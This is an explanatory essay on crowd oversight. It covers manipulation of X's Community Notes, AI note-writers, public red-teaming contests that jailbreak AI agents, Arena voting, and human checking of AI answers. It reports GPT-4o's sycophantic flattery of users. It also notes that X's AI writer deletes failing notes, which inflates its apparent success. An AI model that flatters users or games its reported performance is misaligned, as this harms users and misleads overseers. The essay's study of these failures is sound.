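*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X published between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Notes about health or politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by accounts with many followers.

Publication changed how people rated notes. Ratings arrived 39% faster once a note appeared, and 90% faster for notes that later disappeared. People who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more hostile. These opponents cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after publication, but when the researchers recalculated the scores without their ratings, the notes that had disappeared gained the most.

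Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised voting explains the disappearances better than poor quality does, but their evidence is limited. Some notes pass the threshold because their first few raters happen to like them, and further ratings would pull them back below it even without any hostility. Removing a note's critics also tends to raise its score whether or not the critics were right. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation with their data.

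### A simulation in which every rater is honest

Nobody knows for certain which real notes deserve publication, so it is hard to count the algorithm's mistakes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, avoided this problem by inventing the notes and the raters. They ran X's public code on simulated sets of 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.84 million ratings spread among them much as on the real site. Each note had a true helpfulness and viewpoint, so the researchers could compare the software's decisions with the correct ones. They used two main measures of error:

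- The **suppression rate** is the share of helpful notes that the software does not publish.
- The **pollution rate** is the share of published notes that are unhelpful.

A 40% suppression rate means a 60% hit rate, and a 40% pollution rate means 60% precision. "Unhelpful" includes notes whose viewpoint is too far to one side, so an accurate but one-sided note counts as pollution.

In a small test where 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes, the software suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and only 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. In the larger simulations, notes averaged only about 92 ratings each. Truong and colleagues put both error rates at 30–40% in their baseline, which had no polarisation or dishonest raters, although they also describe suppression as above 40% in every condition with honest raters. Having fewer ratings probably explains much of the increase, but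 the notes were also more varied.

The error rates then changed with the kind of bias, even though every rater was still honest.

| Change among notes or honest raters | Helpful notes suppressed | Published notes that are unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Notes become more polarised | Above 40% throughout | Rises to almost 80% |
| Raters become more polarised | Above 40% throughout | Falls |
| Raters mostly rate notes from their own side | Rises | Rises |
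| Raters mostly rate notes from the other side | Falls | Falls |
| Raters differ more in how lenient they are | Rises above 80% | Falls |

Polarised raters may reduce pollution because the software can more easily identify each person's side. When people rate only their own side's notes, the software has few opposing ratings with which to detect that a note is one-sided.

In the baseline, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published, so many of the mistakes must have been close calls. These error rates therefore do not mean that 30–40% of published notes are false, and the simulation is compatible with the earlier evidence that published notes are mostly accurate.

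### Why the filter fails near 12%

Truong and colleagues next added dishonest raters who, acting independently, rated unhelpful notes normally but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this every time, both error rates reached 100%, meaning the software published only unhelpful notes.

Such a small minority can do this much damage because the publication threshold is hard to reach. In the earlier scoring example, raters scored a note on average 0.5 higher than the rest of the model predicted, and the note still needed 36 ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40. If 12% of the raters switched from "helpful" to "not helpful", that average would fall to 0.38, and no number of similar ratings would get the note published.

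X's filter is supposed to prevent this by removing raters unless at least two-thirds of their ratings match the statuses that notes receive. When dishonest raters are few, honest raters largely determine which notes X publishes, and the filter removes most of the dishonest raters because they keep voting against those notes. As their numbers grow, they keep more helpful notes from being published, so their "not helpful" votes on those notes match the result and honest "helpful" votes do not. Once they make up about 12% of raters, the filter stops detecting them because their own votes have begun to determine the statuses it compares them with. In simulations of coordinated groups, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

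The researchers blame the breakdown on the filter, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because their supplementary tests gave similar results with the filter switched off. The filter may have provided little protection even when it was removing the right people.

If 12% of the readers checking AI transcripts were saboteurs who never flagged anything, the crowd could still be useful. In the earlier example of two-of-three voting with independent errors, the combined hit rate would fall from 89.6% to about 79%. That is a serious loss, but the crowd would still send most harmful transcripts to the next stage.

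However, a filter based on agreement would be even worse at finding these saboteurs. The readers would flag so few transcripts that someone who never flagged any would agree with the final verdict more than 99% of the time. Seeded tests would expose this person, unless they could recognise the tests.

### Groups that target one side

In another set of simulations, the dishonest raters voted down helpful notes from only one side. They had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every targeted note, but notes from the other side were almost unaffected. The share of targeted notes that the software published fell from about 20% to 1%.

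Bad-faith raters began to suppress more of the notes they targeted when they made up only about 5% of raters. If honest raters were also polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their side, a bad-faith group of about that size could in the worst case suppress 90% of its targets.

This kind of sabotage is harder to notice from the quality of the remaining notes because half of the system still works normally. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden fall in the number of notes published from one side. But an operator would first need to know which side each note belonged to, and the software estimated this less accurately as the number of dishonest raters grew.

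Twenty per cent of X's roughly 605,000 monthly contributors would be about 121,000 people. The simulation scattered dishonest raters at random, but a real group could be much smaller if it concentrated on a few notes. On a note with 40 honest ratings, for example, ten dishonest ones would make up 20% of the total.

### What the simulation left out

A simulation cannot show how many dishonest raters X has, or what they want. Truong and colleagues matched their simulation to the real proportions of "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings, but many combinations of assumptions would produce the same proportions. Like X's algorithm, the simulation reduces each person's viewpoint to a single number. It also lets dishonest raters identify every helpful note correctly, which real ones could not do.

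Truong and colleagues describe tests only of the core scoring formula and the filter. X has other safeguards, which Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, list:

- X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and can discard those ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side before publishing a note.
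- It waits for more ratings before showing a note that has just passed the threshold.

Most of these safeguards stop X from publishing a bad note. Only discarding suspicious ratings would also help a good note that a group was voting down. But X, quoted in Social Media Today, promised only that one upgrade would stop suspiciously correlated ratings from helping notes reach "helpful" status. X therefore seems better protected against groups that promote notes than against groups that suppress them.

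There is still a risk that raters could get lower-quality notes published. Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford and X, found that up to 10.7% of these notes could be pushed over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings. This figure applies to the core formula without the other safeguards.

X has since added safeguards, including a check on whether a note scores much worse among contributors whom X itself asked to rate it. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, which helped them turn the finding into a working defence but also gives them an interest in presenting the system as secure. They point out that a bad note may not stay public for long, because publication attracts more ratings. Some of the disappearances that Chuai and colleagues counted may therefore have been bad notes that were rightly removed.

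### Evidence of real campaigns

The best-documented campaign took place during Britain's 2024 general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that tried to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. The five voted down 97% of the corrective notes on these posts. They also wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Two were active almost only during the election.

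The identical wording and shared targets are good evidence of coordination, but Indicator could not determine who ran the accounts. Some of the accounts' arguments against the notes were correct. An unusually high share of the notes they targeted lost "helpful" status, though other people also voted on those notes.

Five accounts could plausibly get a note hidden if it had only just passed. Suppose 40 people rate a note an average of 0.5 higher than the rest of the model predicts, which gives it a score of 0.41. Five "not helpful" ratings could lower the score to about 0.35, and X would then hide the note. A note that started at 0.57 would fall only to about 0.50 and stay public. These figures assume that the software attributes none of the opposition to the raters' viewpoints.

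Other groups have asked for votes openly. CJR reports that in March 2025 the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its X posts. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The note lost its "helpful" status after about 24 hours. CJR found at least 20 similar requests by this channel and another called The General.

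The requests are strong evidence that people try to organise votes, but weaker evidence that the attempts work, because nearly a third of published notes disappear anyway and CJR could not show how many subscribers voted.

The evidence against Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign is weaker still. Legal Insurrection's *Harris-Walz Campaign Pushes Volunteers to Manipulate X’s Community Notes* repeats a claim by The Federalist, another conservative outlet, that the campaign told volunteers on the chat service Discord to vote notes down. Musk said X was investigating. Legal Insurrection suggests the alleged voting explains why so few of the campaign's posts carried notes, but contributors often fail to agree on election notes even without organised interference.

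### Open data and secrecy

Much of this research was possible because X published its code and ratings. Truong and colleagues ran the real code, Chuai and colleagues could follow votes on individual notes, and Selvam and colleagues found a weakness that X then tried to fix. Publishing the code and ratings also helps people who want to manipulate the system, since they can study how it works and check whether their efforts are succeeding.

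Openness also influenced the original design. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain in *The Making of Community Notes* that, with public data and code, simply adding up votes would have been too easy to manipulate. The team tried several kinds of algorithm and chose bridging partly because it offered some natural resistance to manipulation.

Secrecy makes weaknesses harder to find, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the defences work. Meta uses a similar system and plans to publish data comparable to X's. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content policies, examined the plan to expand the system outside the United States, but Meta gave it only confidential summary figures. The Board reports in *Community Notes* that it therefore could not assess how well the system had performed. It recommended that Meta leave out countries with a history of large disinformation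 networks until data showed that its safeguards were adequate. It also called for researchers to have access to the data.

Some defences do not depend on secrecy. If X chooses at random whom to ask about a note, a group that knows this still cannot choose the raters. Internet Eyes and US HomeGuard used the same principle in deciding which pictures each viewer saw. An operator can also publish its scoring rules while keeping its raters' identities and its seeded tests secret.

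A company that used volunteers to check AI agents could not be as open as X. The posts that Community Notes contributors judge are already public, whereas agent transcripts, like the Internet Eyes footage, would need protection from leaks. The company could still publish its scoring code and anonymised ratings. Outsiders could then look for groups that voted together, but they would need to see at least a sample of the transcripts to tell whether those groups were wrong.

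## AI writers and human raters in Community Notes

Until September 2025, people wrote every Community Note and voted on which ones X should publish. That month X began letting AI accounts propose notes too, but kept the voting for people. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a proposal by X staff and academics, had recommended this division of labour in June. A year later, six accounts run by X were writing more than half of the notes X published.

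Community Notes is a closer parallel to AI oversight than the camera schemes are, because its volunteers now spend much of their time judging what an AI has produced.

### How an AI account gets in

Anyone can build an AI writer, but it must submit 50 practice notes and pass automatic checks before raters see its notes. According to Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes, almost all the links in the practice notes must work, almost none of the notes may be abusive, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find them helpful. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started this process and 32 had gone on to submit notes to raters. Raters see a label on these notes saying that AI wrote them.

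AI writers can only propose notes on posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok, X's chatbot, a question such as "@grok is this true?" A new AI writer may propose ten notes a day. X then bases the limit on the share of the writer's notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A difference of 10 percentage points allows 50 notes a day, and 20 points allows 500.

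### From a tenth to more than half

*An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the first successful AI writers, had written 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than twice as many as any other contributor. Raters had found 174 of them helpful.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for the first seven months. Purnell wrote it for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes European-style rules on content moderation. In December 2025, AI accounts wrote 5.6% of all notes. If human notes were rated helpful at their average rate that month, AI accounts wrote about 12% of the notes rated helpful. Later counts cover different groups of accounts.

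| Period | Share of helpful notes | Whose notes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 12% (estimate) | All AI accounts |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3% | Eight AI accounts |
| Mid-May 2026, seven-day average | 53.6% | All AI accounts, plus notes that AI drafted with human help |
| 2–29 June 2026 | 52% | X's own AI writer |
| September 2026 | 55% | X's own AI writer |

The first May figure comes from Indicator. The second comes from the online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, which recorded a peak of 58.8% on 5 May. The September figure comes from DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of AI notes that month, so the share for all AI writers must have been somewhat above 55%.

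X's public data showed what each account wrote, but not who ran it. In May, Indicator attributed the AI notes to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Outsiders learned that X was behind most of the notes only in the autumn, when X's engineers published their paper and code. Overseers can therefore have an open record of what AI accounts do without knowing who controls them.

### Why AI notes reach readers more often

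Purnell analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 active AI accounts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached "helpful" status | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Reached "not helpful" status | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Average ratings per note | 54.8 | 81.3 |
| Total ratings for each helpful note | 304 | 908 |

Because AI notes succeeded twice as often, they made up 7.4% of the notes written but 13.9% of the helpful ones. In June, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes but 52% of helpful ones.

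About a fifth of the gap in publication rates comes from the types of notes that AI accounts and humans write, rather than from their quality. AI accounts can only propose corrections, whereas 17.6% of human notes argued that a post did not need one, and X never publishes those notes. Excluding them raises the human publication rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%.

Easier posts probably explain much of the rest. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote about the same posts. X published 18.0% of these human notes, about twice the usual human rate and the same as the AI rate in Purnell's study. People therefore seem to do much better on the kind of post that AI writers choose. But about half of the posts the AI writer chose had no human note, and those that did may have been unusually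 prominent.

X's own writer is even more selective. Before it drafts a note, a separate model predicts which posts will end up with a helpful one. In June this model discarded 83% of the posts in the largest feed.

Raters also seem to like AI notes slightly better than human ones. Li and Bakker compared the ratings of people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, both notes got the same rating. Raters preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. This advantage is too small to double the publication rate by itself. Raters also knew from the label which notes came from AI, which may have affected their ratings.

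The reasons raters gave suggest that tone and sources matter most. In Li and Bakker's data, raters more often credited AI notes with good sources and less often called them argumentative or biased, but did not find many fewer mistakes in them. In Purnell's data, about 32% of the people who rated a note unhelpful called it incorrect, whether a person or an AI had written it.

AI writers were usually slower than human writers, so speed can't explain their early advantage. They had to wait for users to flag a post, and two-thirds of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample appeared before the AI note. This delay may be why X published only 13.1% of their AI notes, even though raters liked them. By June 2026, X's AI writer was first on 60% of the posts where somebody else also proposed a note, not counting notes it later deleted. Its helpful notes received 55% of all views of helpful notes.

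AI notes also attract fewer ratings. The June shares imply that each note from X's writer received about 40% as many ratings as other notes. Having few ratings should normally hurt a note, because the scoring formula penalises it. But fewer people have also had a chance to object, and X's writer deletes a note when early ratings suggest it will fail, sometimes after only three. Deletion saves raters time and keeps many notes from reaching "not helpful" status, so a low rejection rate is weak evidence of quality. DiResta reports that, counting deleted notes, only about 9% of the notes from X's accounts reach "helpful" status. That is close to the human rate in Purnell's study, although the human rate may have fallen since.

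Better writing may help most on divisive subjects. In Purnell's data, 15.8% of AI notes about politics reached helpful status, against 5.7% of human ones. But AI notes need the same agreement among raters as human notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the ballot count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and both people and AI accounts proposed notes, but none reached helpful status.

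### Notes that AI drafts and people revise

In February 2026 X added collaborative notes, which give people more influence over the text. An experienced contributor flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Other contributors then rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the software decides whether to write a new version.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of AI-generated notes written up to 5 May, covering 10,600 posts. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, so raters' suggestions probably helped. However, only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second, so the scores come largely from different people.

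The software adopted 38% of criticisms of a note's sources but only about 1% of value judgements. This seems sensible, since nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable. But it also means that an AI decides which human objections to its own work to accept, though contributors can still vote against the result.

Only 1.8% of these collaborative notes were rated helpful and shown to the public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. Even if the 1.8% counts every version of a note separately, at most about 3% of the posts received one rated helpful. The median collaborative note had five raters, about half as many as a note usually needs to be published.

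These figures don't show that collaboration makes notes worse. About three-quarters of the posts had no other proposed note, so they may have been harder to check or less widely seen. Suggesting a change also takes more effort than pressing a button, and about 5% of suggestions objected to the use of AI in Community Notes.

### X's case and its critics

X's engineers argue that AI has greatly increased the number of notes while people still decide which ones are shown. Between 1 September 2025 and 20 September 2026, the number of helpful notes a day rose by 86%. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Keith Coleman, who runs the product side of X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on the site shows people value them.

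Miller and colleagues infer that on the 42% of posts with only AI notes, people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some probably did, but the figures cannot distinguish them from people who may never have seen the post, or who may have stopped writing notes because an AI usually wrote one first.

DiResta objects that Community Notes was supposed to shift the power to decide what was misleading from the company to users. X has now regained much of that power by writing most of the published notes itself. Raters can only approve or reject notes that have been written, so whoever writes most of them has a large say in which posts receive one.

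The two sides also disagree about whether outsiders can compete. X's engineers say their writer uses the same public interface, admission tests and limits as everyone else's. DiResta points out that outsiders must pay for Grok and for access to X's posts, which X's engineers can use for free. In June X's writer drafted about 240,000 notes to get about 3,600 helpful ones, and an unpaid outsider could hardly afford to draft that many. Both accounts can be true, because the operator with the most money has an advantage even under equal rules. The limits apply per account, so an operator with six accounts can propose up to 3,000 notes a day.

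DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several years, met other obstacles when building an AI writer for the 2026 midterms. Many state and local government websites block bots but not people, so the AI writer often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat information that an election official had already published.

### Whether people are giving up

Purnell found no sign that AI was displacing human writers. Based on the study's monthly totals, people wrote about 2,000 notes a day in September 2025 and nearly 2,400 a day in March 2026. But AI accounts were writing only 12.7% of notes then, and their share grew much larger in the following months.

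More recent figures suggest that people are at least getting fewer notes published. Suppose X published 100 helpful notes a day just before AI writers arrived. An 86% increase would bring the total to 186 a day by September 2026. X's own accounts wrote 55% of these, or about 102, leaving 84 for everyone else. The number written by people therefore fell by more than 16%, since bots run by other companies and by researchers wrote some of the 84.

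This does not prove that AI drove people away. Human participation was already weakening in 2025, and people may be writing as many notes as before while raters spend their time on AI notes. Either way, the fall in published human notes could reduce participation further if publication encourages people to keep writing, although the evidence that it does is uncertain.

Losing writers could also mean losing raters, because 83% of the people who rate collaborative notes have earned the right to write notes themselves. If such people left because AI had taken over the writing, X would lose some of the most experienced people checking the AI's notes.

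Grok may also draw people away from Community Notes. Someone who doubts a post can ask the chatbot and get an answer almost at once, without waiting for ten strangers to agree on a note. Raters don't vote on that answer. X uses such questions to find posts that may need notes, so Grok also brings work to the scheme. Nobody knows how many people who ask Grok would otherwise have written or rated a note.

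The labels "human" and "AI" also don't separate the notes cleanly. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes cited an answer from Grok as a source, and other writers may have used a chatbot without saying so.

### Whether raters still check the AI

Purnell estimates that people spent about 840,000 hours rating notes over the seven months, or roughly 4,100 hours a day. Reading every transcript in the earlier AI example would take 50,000 hours a day, more than ten times as long. Laprevotte argues that the main bottleneck is now selecting notes rather than writing them.

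People marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which took about 6,900 hours, or 16% of the time they spent on AI notes. Many of these notes were accurate but missed the point, such as one that identified the origin of a character in a meme when the post was a joke. The ratings are encouraging in one respect, because they show that many people consider whether an AI note makes sense in context and do not approve it just because it is true.

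It is less clear how carefully raters check the facts. Purnell assumed that each rating takes 1.5 minutes, in which a rater would have to read the post, the note and an average of more than two linked sources. Some raters may instead see a familiar name such as Reuters and trust that the article supports the claim. Others may ask Grok, which would do little to catch an error in a note that Grok had written.

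X trained a version of Grok on past Community Notes data to write notes that people find helpful, and another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. This training should improve notes if raters reward accuracy, but it could make mistakes more convincing if they also reward a neutral tone and respectable-looking links.

None of these studies measured how often raters approve false AI notes. Li and Bakker, Purnell, and Miller and colleagues all used approval as their measure of success. A medical check found 97% of vaccine notes accurate, but it dates from 2024, before AI writers joined. X could measure how often raters approve false AI notes by having experts check a random sample of published AI notes, or by planting deliberately false ones as a test.

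The tests would have to keep the false notes away from the public entirely, because even an unpublished draft can spread. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston to 2017. Contributors never approved the note, but screenshots circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

X doesn't publish an AI note in Community Notes unless enough people rate it, so a shortage of raters mainly means that useful corrections go unseen. Most AI agents, by contrast, act unless somebody stops them, so a shortage of reviewers would let harmful actions through along with harmless ones. A company could copy X's rule by making an agent wait for approval, but only for actions rare enough that people had time to consider each one.

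## Crowds that already test and rate AI systems

Volunteers rate AI-written notes on Community Notes, and non-experts also evaluate AI in other settings. Some enter contests to make models fail, some vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and many more press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button while using a chatbot. Contest entrants differ most from the camera viewers because they try to cause failures instead of waiting for them, so the rarity that makes watchers miss targets matters much less.

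### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, could red-team chatbots from eight companies. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They included 220 college students the organisers had brought from 18 states. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 challenges as they could, such as making a chatbot get a sum wrong, invent a place or reveal a hidden card number.

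Participants submitted a conversation when they thought they had succeeded. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions and 2,702 acceptances. The slides put the acceptance rate at 45.39%, but the rate calculated from those totals is 42.3%. Independent judges then reviewed the accepted submissions and awarded points.

If each submission is treated as an alert, the participants' precision was about 42%, roughly a hundred times that of the watchers in the earlier AI example. The participants knew which failure they were trying to cause and could see whether it had happened. Assuming everyone used one full session, they produced one accepted failure per 42 minutes of work, compared with one harmful transcript per 500 hours of reading in the earlier example.

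Skill still made a difference. Judges accepted 58 of the top three contestants' 72 submissions, or 81%, and the winner was studying AI at Stanford. Participants also concentrated on some challenges, even though the challenges appeared in random order. They held 2,350 conversations about the hidden card number but only 191 about whether a model overcorrected when asked about minority groups. This may be because some challenges took more attempts.

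A report on the results in 2024 found that the chatbots were fairly hard to push into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into factual errors, according to ITPro Today. The overall acceptance rate combines both kinds of failure, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the models were.

DEF CON changed the format the following year. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that participants practised reporting flaws in one model, using a shared testing framework from Britain's AI safety institute, instead of hunting for single prompts that worked on several models. The new format is probably more useful to a developer, since one bad reply may be a fluke.

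### Opening the tests to any adult

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online event in autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States, including the many who could not travel to a hacker convention. It enrolled 457 people. The tasks needed little technical knowledge. Participants tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, faulty itineraries from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers then drew a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software in person. An AI oversight scheme could recruit in the same way, by letting anyone try and giving harder work to those who do well.

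Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own testers tend to use the company's categories of harm and may come from too few backgrounds to notice harms outside them. A similar event run from Singapore in late 2024 tried to fill that gap. More than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). A native speaker may recognise at once an insult that a foreign engineer would miss, so an ordinary resident can be better qualified for this work than an AI specialist. However, several members of Kennedy's team helped run these events, and their paper does not compare the results with what an in-house team would have found.

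### Larger contests and a smaller pool of able testers

The largest public contest of 2025 tested AI agents. From 8 March to 6 April, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran the contest. The success rate ranged from 1.5% for the most robust model to 6.5% for the least robust, and every model failed many times. At DEF CON, accepted submissions amounted to about 15% of conversations, but many of those submissions were for factual errors, so comparing the two contests' rates does not show how much models had improved.

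Software judged the 1.8 million attempts, which were too many to read by hand. The UK AI Security Institute helped calibrate the software and reviewed appeals. Appeals correct only successes that were wrongly rejected, because contestants have no reason to challenge an attempt that was wrongly accepted. The count of 62,000 successes may therefore be somewhat too high, unless the calibration or another check caught the wrongly accepted attempts.

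Thousands of people entered, but a few produced a large share of the successes. The top ten contestants had 8,955 between them, counting each combination of model and forbidden behaviour once per person. That is at least 14% of the total. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the participants as "expert red teamers", which suggests that open entry did not produce a cross-section of the public.

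A later contest drew more than 400 people, who made over 250,000 attempted attacks on 13 leading models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, reports that every model failed at least once. More capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so testers who can defeat the best-defended model may be especially valuable.

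How the companies used the results is harder to establish. Gray Swan gave its sponsoring laboratories the full set of attacks from the 2025 contest so they could test their next models. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that companies have made their models substantially more robust since 2024. In that year's first contest, clever participants could usually defeat even the better-protected models within about a day. The contests probably helped, but the companies were also doing their own security work, and Fredrikson sells this kind of testing.

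As models improve, fewer people can test them. The best performer on Gray Swan's original site was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Testing an agent now often means setting up a simulated website or forum for it to read, which takes more technical skill. Fredrikson said the pool of people both able and willing to do the testing had shrunk. The company's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but he thinks it would be shrinking without a lot of work to keep them engaged. In October 2026 the company launched a contest with $300,000 in prizes, and it has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. Fredrikson believes an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

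### Voting for the better answer

Contests measure whether a model can fail. Preference voting measures which model people like. On Arena, a public website unrelated to Gray Swan's contest platform of the same name, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site reveals the names afterwards and combines many votes into a ranking. The usual method gives each model a score and assumes that

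chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

Hiding the models' names stops voters from favouring a brand, but presentation can still influence them. Longer answers and tidy formatting tend to attract votes. Voters can see in seconds that an answer is clear and friendly, while checking its facts might take half an hour. The site's operators have adjusted its rankings to separate the effect of style from that of content.

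A small preference for style can outweigh a difference in accuracy. Suppose model A is right and model B is wrong in 10% of comparisons, and the two are equally accurate in the rest. Voters notice B's error half the time and then choose A. In all other comparisons, 55% of voters choose B because they prefer its layout. A wins 5% of the comparisons through accuracy and 45% of the remaining 95%, for a total of about 48%. B therefore ranks higher despite being less accurate, and collecting more votes would make that result more certain.

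Anyone can vote, and closely ranked models differ by small margins, so a fairly small number of dishonest votes can change the models' order unless the operator detects them.

### When approval trained a model to flatter

Companies also collect ratings from ordinary chatbot users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help teach its models how to behave. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health.

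The update had added a training signal based on the thumbs ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's assessment that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have tipped the model towards flattery. The ratings were therefore one likely cause among several, although OpenAI at first attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

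A company can change its model's behaviour by giving user approval more weight, even if users' ratings stay the same. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about a reckless plan to leave a job. A candid reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and judgement but 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The two are level when approval counts for a third.

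Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users responded well to it in A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions to different groups. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, these results persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. Its other evaluations had not caught the problem, and it had told testers to look at tone and style without mentioning flattery.

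A few testers with a specific worry can be right when thousands of users are content. Each user in the A/B tests could honestly prefer a supportive reply, but they shared the same bias, so having many of them was no safeguard. Other users noticed the pattern after the release and complained. The thumbs buttons recorded whether a person liked one reply, while a written complaint could describe what was wrong with the model's behaviour as a whole. Anyone designing an oversight pool should probably collect both ratings and written complaints.

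### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to look for errors in an AI's answers, which the thumbs ratings did not do. The AI answered hard questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, each with two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

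In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they gave an answer, questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Telling some of them about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

The overall score doesn't show how well people caught the AI's mistakes. Each of the 192 participants saw one question on which the AI's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of them got it right, a hit rate of 37.5%. The published accuracy implies that participants also did not choose the AI's answer on about 17% of the questions it had got right.

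| Participant's final answer | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the AI | 72 | about 100 |
| Agreed with the AI | 120 | about 476 |

Only about four in ten disagreements were justified. A disagreement roughly doubled the odds that the AI was wrong, whereas a flag in the earlier transcript example multiplied the odds by 40. The 72 successes overstate people's skill, because in 20 of them the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself or combined what it told them to reach the right answer. Catching contradictions would work less well with a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

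Half the participants had first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the AI had got wrong. The improvement on those questions came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Showing reviewers the best case against an AI's answer still seems worth trying, because it takes little effort.

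### More time and better pay

The second experiment gave people better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and were asked to spend about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of the AI's suggestions for what to look up.

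After nearly 1,700 hours of research, the group with suggestions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%. Someone who accepted every AI answer without reading it would have been right 75% of the time. Experts who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

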